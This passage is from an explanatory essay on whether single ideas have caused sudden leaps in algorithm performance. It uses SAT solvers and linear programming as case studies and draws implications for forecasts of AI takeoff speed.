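# How often a single idea has produced a leap in algorithms, and what that implies for AI takeoff

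## What counts as a leap from a single idea

Computers solve problems faster than they used to because engineers have built faster machines and programmers have found better methods. Algorithmic progress means better performance from better methods or software on the same hardware. If last year's program took ten seconds to sort a list and this year's takes one second on the same machine, that tenfold speedup is algorithmic progress.

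Most improvements in algorithms are small and accumulate over years. A few have come quickly, and people tend to credit those to one clever idea. How often a single idea was really responsible matters most for artificial intelligence. If one idea can suddenly multiply performance, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with little warning, and whoever had the idea first could end up far ahead of everyone else. If progress nearly always comes from many small improvements, people can follow the trend and have some time to test systems and write rules as abilities grow.

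Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or to transforming the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes these two uses of the term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by AI's ability, with a fast takeoff lasting minutes to days and a slow one lasting decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by the economy, and calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Warning time is the period between the first visible sign of a leap and its full effect.

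Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps. This lets the researchers build safeguards for the abilities they can foresee and test those safeguards along the way, instead of preparing for systems of any strength at any moment. The paper bases this assumption partly on a base rate, which is how often an event has happened per opportunity (here, leaps per field and year). A base rate needs a reference class, the set of past cases judged similar enough to the new one. The paper concedes that a big enough change of paradigm could put AI outside the reference class it uses.

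### Where the question came from

In 1959, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine was good enough to design a better machine, "an 'explosion' will clearly occur" (quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). He also suspected that there would be little sign of it beforehand, because no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a critical size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the explosion as an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It lists new AI paradigms among the software advances that could feed this acceleration, along with more routine ones such as more efficient training.

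Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to put Good's idea in a form that could be tested against evidence. In the abstract in MIRI's *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* (2013), he called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind one gets by putting computing power or improved algorithms back into designing minds. People had already argued the point from human evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns, so that everyone could see which ones the historical record had already refuted.

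That called for a historical record, and Katja Grace, then a visiting fellow at MIRI, compiled one the same year, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She asked whether progress is smooth or lumpy, and how much of it comes at once from large insights and how much from later tinkering. She expected the size of the jumps to bear on how abrupt an AI transition would be, and on whether a small group could get ahead and stay there. She found mostly incremental gains, though she described the work as a collection of first glances. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), Grace and others at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later extended the search for jumps well beyond computing, to ships, bridges and explosives.

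AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the label "one algorithm" for an argument that a single idea could matter a great deal in AI. If intelligence rests on something conceptually simple, researchers might find it in a single step, and because intelligence is so valuable, that step would be enormous. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before and that jumps have stayed rare. The strength of that reply depends on how well past jumps have been counted, and counting them requires defining what a single jump is.

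### Years of progress at the previous rate

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* converts each jump into years, so that gains in measures as different as bridge length and chess rating can be compared. The researchers first decide what the trend was before the jump. They assume it was linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year) unless the data very clearly follow another pattern, and they take the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch of data they have chosen. They then work out how many years that trend would have needed to produce the new gain, and subtract the years that actually passed.

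Their own example is a metric that was at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, until a new development took it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. By the same calculation, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress at once scores zero.

For an exponential trend the sum uses logarithms. If a field multiplies its performance by *g* each year, and a new method multiplies it by *F* after *t* years, the jump is worth

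$$\frac{\log F}{\log g} - t \text{ years.}$$

A leap is a sudden gain worth at least ten years of progress at the field's previous rate, and a large leap is worth at least a hundred. AI Impacts uses the same two thresholds but calls these gains "discontinuities".

In one hypothetical field, programs double in speed every year, and in another they get 10% faster every year. Overnight, someone in each field finds a method that makes programs ten times faster.

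| | Speed doubles each year | Speed grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the tenfold gain | 3.3 years | about 24 years |
| Gain needed for a leap | 1,024-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Gain needed for a large leap | about 10³⁰-fold | about 13,800-fold |

An improvement by the same factor that would be a leap in the slow field takes only a few years of ordinary work in the fast one. These rates are realistic. Grace reports improvement of 5–15% a year for programs that solve logic puzzles in competitions, and roughly a doubling each year for some programs that solve planning problems.

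Language models are among the areas where algorithms improve fastest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts their gain in algorithmic efficiency at roughly two to six times a year. At those rates, a tenfold improvement is worth between 1.3 and 3.3 years of progress, and a leap would take between a thousandfold and a sixty-million-fold gain. This is a limitation of measuring leaps in years of progress, because three years of AI progress arriving in one night would matter a lot to anyone trying to keep up but would fall well short of a leap.

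The unit also depends on judgement about the trend. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere examined records for travelling around the world. The switch from ships to aircraft in 1931 equals 11 years of progress when measured in days saved, and 40.5 years when measured in halvings of the journey time. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 equals one year on the first measure and 27.5 on the second, so whether it counts as a leap depends on the choice of curve. Counting days saved assumes a linear trend, which eventually predicts negative journey times. AI Impacts partly addresses the problem by labelling a jump "robust" when a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. After two fast jumps in a row, AI Impacts starts a new and steeper trend, which makes later jumps count for less.

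AI Impacts excludes cases such as the first scooter, which took the number of scooters from zero to one and so would count as infinitely many years of progress. It also points out that an intelligence explosion might contain no discontinuity in the strict sense, because each step could be only a little faster than the last. Google DeepMind's smoothness assumption allows for this too, since it rules out large jumps relative to computing power, effort and data, but not relative to calendar time. AI progress could therefore become very fast without any single great idea.

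### What to measure, and on which machine

The same improvement can look sudden on one metric and unremarkable on another. Running time is the most direct measure for an algorithm. When researchers compare two programs over many test problems, they usually quote the geometric-mean speed-up, which is the nth root of the product of the speed-ups on n problems. A program that is 100 times faster on one problem and no faster on another has a geometric-mean speed-up of 10. The ordinary average would be 50.5, which mostly reflects the one large speed-up.

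A modest speed-up can sharply increase the number of problems a program solves within a time limit, because many problems can fall under the limit at once. By contrast, even a large speed-up may barely increase the size of the largest instance a program can handle. If each extra unit of size doubles the work, a program ten times faster can handle instances only about three units larger. Chess programs are also measured by Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. Grace notes that if a chess program keeps doubling in speed, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially while its rating rises linearly. She concludes that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other.

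Anyone can find a leap if they have enough freedom to choose the metric. AI Impacts excludes metrics built to contain one. Its example is the average weekly delivery of seltzer to Grace's street around the time her household discovered a particular grocery store. The useful metrics are those that people in a field were already trying to improve.

Gains from better hardware also have to be separated from gains from better algorithms. If one record was set on a 2000 computer and the next on a 2010 computer, the improvement combines ten years of better chips with ten years of better programs. The cleanest way to separate the two is to run the old and new programs on the same machine. Where nobody has done that, Grace subtracts a rough allowance for hardware from the total gain, and her estimates for chess are very noisy as a result. For AI models, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adapts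 the fixed-hardware idea in two ways, measuring how much less computing power a model needs to reach a given ability and how much more ability a given amount of computing power produces.

A speedup measured on one machine may not hold on another. *Empirical Algorithmics* (2014) compares two algorithms for the same task on three computers. On the first, one algorithm was typically twice as fast as the other. On the second, it was rarely more than 50% faster, and on the third, it was slower more often than it was faster. Some improvements also depend on scale, so they are small with little computing power and grow as programmers use more. These improvements have no single speedup factor, and one old idea can keep producing what looks like new algorithmic progress for as long as computing power keeps growing.

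### One idea or a bundle

A sudden gain can come from one idea or several. A single insight is one idea that can be stated in a sentence or two and without which most of the gain disappears. A bundle is several ideas that people adopted together, none of which accounts for most of the gain. "Use a neural network" doesn't meet the length limit, despite being short, because it covers thousands of separate decisions, and nobody could build a good system from that sentence alone.

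The best evidence on whether a leap came from a single idea comes from ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see how much performance is lost. If a new solver is a hundred times faster than the old one, but only twice as fast with its most famous component switched off, that component accounts for most of the gain. If the solver is still fifty times faster without it, most of the gain came from something else.

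*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments like this on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The researchers changed one component at a time and measured how much computing power the network needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. An older design without any of the improvements needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a network with all of them, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times as much.

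Ablation cannot always split the credit neatly, because the parts of a system interact. If two components do much the same job, removing either one has little effect, so each looks useless. Each looks indispensable if the two work only in combination. An ablation measures what a component contributes given everything else in the system, which may differ from what it contributed when it was introduced.

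### From idea to use

An idea, a good implementation of it and its general adoption are separate events that can be years apart. According to *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* (2023), programmers who implement the same algorithm can get running times that differ by orders of magnitude, even after controlling for the machine and its system software. A sudden gain in the performance record may therefore come from someone implementing an old idea well.

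The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls sudden, large and broad improvements in algorithms rare but possible, and adds that even a fundamental breakthrough might not raise AI abilities straight away. Developers have to make the new method run well on existing hardware and fit it into existing software and habits. Some methods also show their advantage only at large scale, so a small early experiment can make a very good idea look mediocre.

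The lag is the time between an idea's first publication and its large effect on performance. It affects who benefits because, as Grace observed, a lucky group gets further ahead if insights turn into abilities quickly than if the gains arrive over years. A long lag can still give little warning. The idea may sit in print for a decade among hundreds of others that led nowhere, and nobody is warned until someone's results begin to look odd. Sarma and colleagues describe a scenario in which abilities rise quickly inside a laboratory before it deploys anything. If the idea was never published, outsiders' first sign of it might be the finished system.

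## SAT solving: clause learning and the solvers that followed

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether all the conditions on a list can hold at once. Suppose a party has three possible guests. Ann or Bob has to come. If Ann comes, Carol has to come too. Ann and Carol can't both come. A SAT solver is a program that takes conditions like these and either finds a guest list that satisfies all of them or proves that none exists.

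Solvers read each condition as a clause, which is a set of alternatives joined by "or". If A stands for "Ann comes", and B and C do the same for Bob and Carol, the party becomes

$$(A \lor B) \land (\lnot A \lor C) \land (\lnot A \lor \lnot C).$$

The alternatives inside a clause, such as B or not-A, are called its literals. In this example, inviting only Bob satisfies every clause. Three guests allow only eight guest lists, but each extra guest doubles that number. Engineers run solvers on problems with millions of variables to check chip designs and software. SAT is also NP-complete, so a fast method for every SAT problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found one, so progress has come from making solvers faster on the problems that arise in practice.

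### Backtracking and clause learning

The classic method, DPLL, dates from the early 1960s and is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses a variable's value, works out what the guess forces, and backs up if it reaches a contradiction. In the party example, the solver might guess that Ann comes. The second clause then forces Carol to come and the third forces her to stay away. The solver then tries leaving Ann out, which forces Bob to come and satisfies every clause. Working out these forced steps is called unit propagation. When all but one of a clause's literals are false, the last one has to be true.

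DPLL keeps no record of why a guess failed. Suppose the party has twenty more guests, unconnected to Ann, and the solver decides about them first. Whenever it revises one of those twenty decisions, it may try Ann again and reach the same contradiction. In the worst case, this happens about a million times, once for each combination of the twenty decisions.

In 1996, João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah released GRASP, a solver that avoids this. As Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva describe in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers* (2011), GRASP traces each contradiction back to a small set of assignments that were enough to cause it, then adds a clause that rules out that combination. At the party, the new clause would be "not A", and the solver would never try Ann again. GRASP also jumps back to a decision that contributed to the contradiction instead of undoing guesses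 one at a time. Solvers that work this way are called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) solvers. Theorists later proved that clause learning is a more powerful proof system than the one behind DPLL, so on some kinds of problem its advantage grows with the size of the problem.

### What Chaff added

Five years later a group from Princeton, MIT and Berkeley built Chaff. It learned clauses in much the same way as GRASP, but its speed came from a faster method of unit propagation. In *Chaff* (2001), Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues explain that they worked on this step because solvers usually spent more than 90% of their time on it.

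A clause with ten literals forces nothing until nine of them are false. A solver can detect this by keeping a count for each clause and updating it whenever one of its literals becomes false, but most of those updates are wasted. Chaff instead watches only two literals in each clause, chosen from any that aren't false. When one becomes false, the solver looks for another literal that isn't false to watch. If there isn't one, the other watched literal has to be true. Chaff doesn't need to change which literals it watches when it backtracks. An earlier solver, SATO, also watched two literals, but they could move only towards each other, so undoing a guess took as much work as making it.

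Chaff's other new idea was a rule for choosing the next guess, called variable state independent decaying sum (VSIDS). Each literal has a counter, which goes up by one whenever the literal appears in a newly learned clause. The solver guesses the literal with the highest counter. Every so often it divides all the counters by a constant, so recent contradictions count for more than old ones. GRASP's usual rule, dynamic largest individual sum (DLIS), picked the literal that appeared most often in clauses not yet satisfied. The solver therefore had to recount after every assignment, whereas with VSIDS it updates the counters only after a contradiction.

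Moskewicz and colleagues reported that Chaff was one to two orders of magnitude faster than GRASP, SATO and other solvers on difficult problems. On 48 problems from microprocessor verification, Chaff took 48 seconds in total, while GRASP took 770 seconds and left five unsolved. On another set of 100, Chaff solved every problem in under an hour, while GRASP and SATO each failed on 19 of the 20 problems tried. Chaff often had no real advantage on an older, easier collection, where it took 97.6 seconds to solve one group of puzzles and SATO took 99.9.

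The developers attributed the speedup to "efficient engineering" rather than cleverer learning. They credited VSIDS alone with about a tenfold gain on all the hardest problems.

### Switching the ideas off one at a time

Katebi and colleagues tested how much each idea matters by disabling parts of MiniSat, a widely used solver that combines the ideas of GRASP and Chaff. They collected 1,000 problems from twelve application areas, made ten shuffled copies of each, and ran the solver for up to 1,000 seconds on each copy. Besides clause learning, VSIDS and watched literals, they tested restarts, in which the solver drops all its current guesses and starts again but keeps the clauses it has learned. Carla Gomes and colleagues had proposed restarts in 1998 to stop solvers getting stuck after an unlucky early guess.

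| Version of MiniSat | Runs finished (of 10,000) | Runs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full solver | 9,068 | – |
| Without restarts | 8,653 | 415 |
| Without watched literals | 8,409 | 659 |
| Without VSIDS (DLIS instead) | 6,932 | 2,136 |
| Without clause learning | 4,837 | 4,231 |

Clause learning matters most by a wide margin. It counts as a single insight if it accounts for more than half of the total gain, which would be true if a solver with none of the four features finished more than 606 runs. The experiment didn't include such a solver, but it would probably have finished that many, because the version without clause learning still finished 1,437 of the 1,500 runs on circuit testing and product configuration, which were easy for every version.

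Switching off clause learning in this experiment also switched off the long jumps back, so the loss of 4,231 reflects the removal of both. The modified solver was also slower than one designed to work without learning, because it still had to analyse every contradiction to supply VSIDS with the results, and then threw the learned clause away. The effect varied a lot between problems. Without clause learning, MiniSat went from 87 finished runs to none on network configuration, but only from 1,000 to 965 on circuit testing.

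The table slightly overstates the contribution of VSIDS. With random guessing, the solver finished 7,325 runs, 393 more than with DLIS, so part of Chaff's gain here came from dropping a rule that was worse than chance. Restarts helped overall, but the solver did better without them on term-rewriting problems.

These figures count finished runs, so they don't give a speedup factor. They also measure each idea's contribution to a solver from around 2010, after programmers had spent years fitting the parts together.

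### Old solvers on new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared progress in software with progress in hardware by running new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz processor and old solvers on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. Some of the old solvers took work to find. Colleagues supplied the 1996 version of GRASP, and the source code of siege seems to be lost, though the compiled program still ran.

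| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (a version of Chaff) | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| MiniSat | 2008 | 84 | 178 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The best new solver on the old machine solved 106 problems, and the best old solver on the new machine solved 93. Each side's three official entries, which didn't include MiniSat, together solved 124. Over two decades, better algorithms therefore helped about as much as better hardware.

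zChaff did not beat GRASP on either machine. Someone who had only these 200 problems would have concluded that Chaff was no advance at all, while someone with the microprocessor problems would have seen a gain of up to a hundredfold. The choice of benchmark decides whether there was a leap in 2001.

Fichte and colleagues also ran a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the same plain style, which removes most of the difference between one programmer and another. The DPLL solver solved 6 problems on the 1999 machine and 4 on the 2019 machine, while the CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. Faster hardware helped only the solver that learned clauses, so the gain from clause learning was scale-dependent.

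The old solvers' scores are not entirely reliable. Fichte and colleagues noted that they hadn't checked the solvers' answers, and *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) found that some were wrong. Both zChaff and GRASP had reported a solution to a problem that has none. Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus" for this reason, and point out that removing the wrong answers would make the new solvers look better.

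### Slow years and jumps

Biere and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They tracked down 24 solvers, mostly past winners of the annual SAT Competition, and repaired the old code to run on modern systems. They then tested all the solvers on the same 2016 hardware with 2,000 problems from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. No two solvers contradicted each other on any problem.

In their plots, Chaff ranks above GRASP on all six sets, which suggests that the result in the Time Leap Challenge was unusual. But on the four most recent sets, Boehm1, a 1992 solver without clause learning, also ranks above GRASP, and on two of those it ranks above Chaff. The oldest solvers finish few of these large modern problems, so a handful of lucky cases may determine their order. Even so, the first solver with clause learning was not clearly better than the best DPLL solver on every kind of problem.

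Newer solvers did better overall on every set. The improvement was small in most years, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came in 2005, when SatELite won the competition by a big margin. SatELite simplifies a problem before the search begins, mainly by removing variables. In the party example, it could remove the variable for Carol by combining the two clauses that mention her, which leaves "not A". SatELite then passed the simplified problem to MiniSat. MiniSat also entered the competition on its own and did worse, so the difference between the two entries came from simplifying the problem first.

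A later jump is harder to attribute to one idea. In a talk, Biere reported how many problems from the 2022 competition each past winner solves. The 2015 winner solves 222. The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 all solve 237, the 2019 winner solves 245, and the 2020 winner, Kissat, solves 276. Biere and colleagues credit the improvement over these years to a combination of changes. Solvers had begun to run a quick local search alongside the main one, reset their preferred guesses from time to time, and remove variables more aggressively.

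How many years of progress Kissat's 31 extra problems represent depends on where the earlier trend starts. From 2016 to 2019, winners gained 2.7 problems a year, which makes the jump worth 10.6 years, just enough to count as a leap. Starting from 2015 raises the earlier rate to 5.75 problems a year and reduces the jump to 4.4 years. The jump is not good evidence of a leap, because one extra data point changes its size this much.

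Another jump may have come in 2024. According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, the university's new version of Kissat won all three gold medals in the main track, and the runners-up were "far behind" even though they were based on earlier versions of Kissat.

### Has there been a breakthrough since Chaff?

Biere and colleagues wrote *The SAT Museum* partly to answer a claim that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades. They name Sakallah and Marques-Silva, the creators of GRASP, as notable proponents of the claim, and say the paper's results disprove it.

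Both sides have a stake in the answer. Biere and colleagues admit that they all take part in the SAT Competition or help to organise it, and some of the winning solvers are Biere's, so they benefit from evidence that solvers keep improving. They also acknowledge that developers tune new solvers on problems from past competitions. For that reason, Biere and colleagues included problem sets from as far back as 2002. Sakallah and Marques-Silva invented the technique that any later breakthrough would have to match.

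The Time Leap results give the sceptics some support. On the 2019 machine, siege from 2003 solved 93 of the 200 problems, MiniSat from 2008 solved 178 and MapleSAT from 2019 solved 195, so most of the improvement had arrived by 2008. However, MiniSat left only 22 problems unsolved, which gave later solvers little room to do better, and the problems came from contests held in 2009 and 2012. Biere and colleagues also cite a study co-written by Marques-Silva in which recent contest winners, used as components of programs for a related optimisation problem, beat MiniSat on only two families of problems. In another such use, a newer solver beat MiniSat by a large margin.

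The two sides are mostly talking about different things. The museum's plots are convincing evidence that solvers have improved a great deal since 2003, but not that any one new idea since then has mattered as much as clause learning. Biere and colleagues left the causes of the jumps for later work.

### Solvers improved by AI

Since 2025, language models have been doing some of this work. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system built at the chip company NVIDIA. One language model plans changes to a solver and another writes the code. The system then checks the new solver's answers, tests its speed on 400 problems and starts the next round. SATLUTION began with five solvers from the 2024 competition and ran for 70 rounds.

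Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the problems from the 2025 competition, which the system had not been given. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. The winner and runner-up of the actual competition solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. The best new solver therefore solved 4% more problems than the winner, a smaller gain than Kissat's in 2020. Progress was fast for the first five to ten rounds and then slowed, as the system accumulated many small improvements. The final code differed from the starting solvers by more than 10,000 lines, which Yu and colleagues say makes it difficult to isolate the effect of any one change.

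They present this as a victory over human-designed solvers, but the 2025 winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, was partly the work of a language model. In the official SAT Competition results, it solved 173 of the problems that have a solution, ten more than the runner-up.

Other projects let a language model rewrite only selected parts of a solver. *AutoSAT* (2026) reports beating MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems but Kissat, a much stronger solver, on only 4. A related system in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) still lost to ordinary solvers with well-chosen settings on one family of problems. New ideas have to compete with this kind of tuning, which on that family cut Kissat's average solving time, including a penalty for unsolved problems, from 2,230 seconds to 487.

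The largest gains so far come from replacing a general-purpose solver with specialized ones. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, had AI agents write a separate solver from scratch for each of 189 families of problems. Three agents worked on each family, at an average of $37 and an hour and a half per agent. The researchers then compared the best of the resulting solvers with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on that family. As in the SATLUTION tests, the new solvers ran on problems that the agents had not seen during development.

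The specialists scored better on 64% of the families, and the geometric-mean improvement was 12-fold, or fivefold when the time needed to check the solvers' proofs is included. These are ratios of penalised scores, so they reflect extra problems solved as well as speed. The improvement was at least a hundredfold on 27% of the families, or on 14% with checking included. One specialist detects problems that amount to placing rooks on a chessboard and immediately proves that they have no solution, because they would require more rooks than rows.

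Green and colleagues found no new algorithms in the specialists. The agents had combined known techniques, using at least forty different strategies across the collection. "Write a new solver for each kind of problem" is a short idea, but like "use a neural network" it leaves nearly all the decisions open. The specialists also have an easier job than a general solver, since most reject problems from outside their own family. Green and colleagues put specialists into five real systems, and the specialists beat the existing tools on new inputs in only two.

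An early version of this approach did produce a general solver, built from more than a hundred specialists. Green and colleagues report that it won the SAT track at the 2026 competition, although a different solver won overall. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a research group's account of the event, names the overall winner as satsuma-iter+kissat, which solved 276 problems. It combines Kissat with Satsuma, a tool for symmetry breaking. If two guests are interchangeable, symmetry breaking saves the solver from also trying the arrangement with them swapped.

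Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) report a much larger improvement in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*. Their AI agents reduced the number of steps a solver needed by more than 38-fold on problems with 2,560 variables. But the agents started with an unusual solver that imitates a physical system, and the test problems were random, with a solution planted in each. The result is therefore weak evidence about the solvers that engineers use. Large improvements are easier to find in a program that few people have tried to improve.

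### A leap that took two ideas

Chaff came five years after GRASP and was ten to a hundred times faster on hard problems. At the 5–15% a year that Grace found in later competitions, that gain is worth roughly 11 to 89 years of progress, after subtracting the five years between the solvers. This makes it a leap, but not a large one. The rate before 2001 may have been higher. If solvers had already been getting more than 17% faster each year, a tenfold gain would not count as a leap, and above 36% a hundredfold gain would not either. Chaff was also a leap only on some problems, chiefly the hard industrial ones its developers cared about.

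Clause learning is the closest thing SAT solving has to a single insight, since it fits in a sentence and removing it cuts the number of runs MiniSat finishes by nearly half. But it was published five years before the leap. Most of Chaff's improvement came from VSIDS, judging by both the developers' tenfold estimate and the ablation, and VSIDS depends on the contradictions that a clause-learning solver analyses. The leap needed both ideas, as clause learning without VSIDS had not been enough in GRASP.

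## Linear and integer programming: interior-point methods and the jump of 1998

A SAT solver looks for any arrangement that meets all the conditions. In linear and integer programming, the aim is to find the best one ("programming" here is an old word for planning). Suppose a carpenter makes tables and benches. A table earns $500 and takes six hours to build and one to paint. A bench earns $400 and takes four hours to build and two to paint. The carpenter has 24 hours a week for building and six for painting. With *x* tables and *y* benches, and profit in hundreds of dollars, the problem is

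$$\text{maximize } 5x+4y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 6x+4y\le 24,\quad x+2y\le 6,\quad x,y\ge 0.$$

This is a linear program, because the profit and the limits involve only sums of fixed multiples of the variables. Airlines, power companies and telephone networks solve linear programs with millions of variables. An integer program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers, which matters if benches can only be sold whole.

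### Along the edges or through the middle

On a graph, the plans that stay within every limit fill a four-sided area. Its corners are the plans to make nothing, four tables, three benches, or three tables and one and a half benches. At least one corner is always a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig designed in 1947, starts at a corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. For the carpenter, it might go from making nothing to four tables ($2,000) and then to three tables and one and a half benches ($2,100). It stops there because the next corner, three benches, earns only $1,200.

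Large problems have far more corners. The simplex method usually visits few of them, but Schrijver, in *The New Linear Programming Method of Karmarkar*, describes problems that Klee and Minty constructed to force Dantzig's version to visit all 2ⁿ corners of a distorted *n*-dimensional cube.

An interior-point method goes through the middle of the area instead. One type, the log-barrier method, adds a penalty for getting close to any limit. Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, compares it to an invisible fence that gives a dog a stronger shock the nearer it gets to the edge of the yard. For the carpenter, the solver would maximize

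$$5x+4y+\mu\,[\ln(24-6x-4y)+\ln(6-x-2y)+\ln x+\ln y].$$

Each logarithm falls sharply as the plan approaches a limit, and μ sets the strength of this penalty. The solver lowers μ in stages. With μ = 1 the best plan is 3.10 tables and 0.99 benches, with μ = 0.1 it is 3.06 and 1.38, and with μ = 0.01 it is 3.01 and 1.49, which is close to the optimal corner. Each step requires solving a large system of equations, so it takes much more computation than a simplex step, but the solver needs far fewer steps.

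### Karmarkar's claim

In April 1984, Narendra Karmarkar of AT&T Bell Laboratories presented an interior-point method that he said was about 50 times faster than the simplex method on the largest problems he had tried. The *New York Times* reported it on the front page. Five years earlier, the paper had also given front-page coverage to Leonid Khachiyan, who found the first method for linear programs whose running time provably grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Khachiyan's method turned out to be too slow to be useful in practice, but Karmarkar's had a better running-time guarantee and was supposedly fast in practice too.

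A fifty-fold gain would have been a leap. Robert Bixby, who developed the commercial solver CPLEX, writes in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) that the simplex codes on sale had barely changed in their basic form since the early 1970s. Even if they had been getting 10% faster each year, a fifty-fold gain would have equaled 41 years of progress.

But nobody outside AT&T could check it. Schrijver, writing shortly afterwards, reports that Karmarkar refused to give full details of the test problems, programs and running times. At a conference in 1985, Karmarkar claimed a speedup of 50 or 100 times, and other researchers complained that they couldn't reproduce the results. One of them, Martin Beale, told the *Boston Globe* that he habitually mistrusted all secret mathematics.

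AT&T then built KORBX, which combined an interior-point program with an eight-processor supercomputer. It cost millions of dollars and was largely a commercial failure. In 1989 Shanno, Irvin Lustig and Roy Marsten compared their own interior-point code, OB1, with the results AT&T had finally published, and KORBX performed worse. AT&T had patented Karmarkar's method by then, and told the three not to sell OB1. They eventually joined CPLEX and wrote an interior-point code there, which they called a "barrier" code to avoid the patent. Shanno was on one side of this dispute, but his account of the technical history is detailed. He reports that KORBX didn't use the patented method. A member of the KORBX team told him that it used a simpler one, which the Soviet mathematician I. Dikin had published in 1967.

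Karmarkar's method also had a predecessor. In 1985 Margaret Wright presented a proof that it was a special case of the log-barrier method, which Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick had set out in a 1968 book. Fiacco and McCormick knew that their method could solve linear programs, but didn't pursue this because they expected the simplex method to be faster. Wright (2005) recalls in *The interior-point revolution in optimization* that by the early 1980s almost everyone considered barrier methods a closed chapter.

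Fiacco and McCormick were probably right about the computers of 1968. Shanno lists several obstacles. Computers had too little memory for the large systems of equations, and nobody had developed good ways to solve such systems when most of the coefficients are zero. There was no good rule for lowering μ. The method also had to start from a plan that met all the limits, and finding one could be as hard as solving the whole problem. Researchers overcame these obstacles over the following two decades, several only after Karmarkar had revived interest in the subject. "Go through the middle" is short enough to be a single insight, but on its own it had produced a slow program.

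### The simplex method catches up

Bixby credits the excitement over Karmarkar's claim with reviving work on the simplex method, which Karmarkar was trying to replace, and partly with the early development of CPLEX, first released in 1988. Developers found much better ways to handle large problems in which most coefficients are zero. They also turned the dual simplex method into a general-purpose tool. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose variables are prices for the limits in the first (for the carpenter, the value of one more hour of building or painting). Lemke proposed in 1954 that solvers work on these prices instead of the plan, but for decades commercial codes rarely did so except when re-solving a slightly changed problem.

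By 1994, both approaches could solve problems that had once seemed intractable. *Theory and Practice for Interior-Point Methods*, a commentary from that year, judges that interior-point methods were ahead on many very large problems, which is a much weaker claim than a fifty-fold advantage.

Bixby measured how much CPLEX improved on linear programs between 1988 and 2004. Better algorithms made it about 3,300 times faster, and computers became about 1,600 times faster. Together, these gains made solving linear programs more than five million times faster, in a field that many experts had thought was finished. The algorithms improved by about 66% a year on average. At that rate, a fifty-fold gain takes less than eight years.

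The figure of 3,300 can't be divided between the ideas behind it. For each problem, Bixby ran the interior-point code and two versions of the simplex method and counted only the fastest, and he didn't publish a total without the interior-point code. He reports that by 2012 either the interior-point code or the dual simplex method was fastest on most problems, with the interior-point code increasingly ahead on large ones because it can use many processor cores at once. Since the dual simplex method was still often the fastest, much of the gain would probably have remained without interior-point methods.

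### Thirty years of theory in one release

The carpenter's best plan includes half a bench. Rounding down to three tables and one bench gives $1,900, and rounding up takes 26 hours of building, which is more than the carpenter has. The best whole-number plan is four tables and no benches, for $2,000.

Integer solvers find such plans by branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and gets one and a half benches. It then splits the problem into two branches, one with at most one bench and the other with at least two. With at least two benches, the best plan is two tables and two benches, for $1,800. With at most one, it is three and a third tables and one bench, for $2,067, so the solver splits that branch again, into at most three tables ($1,900) and at least four ($2,000). A hard problem can need millions of branches, each with its own linear program.

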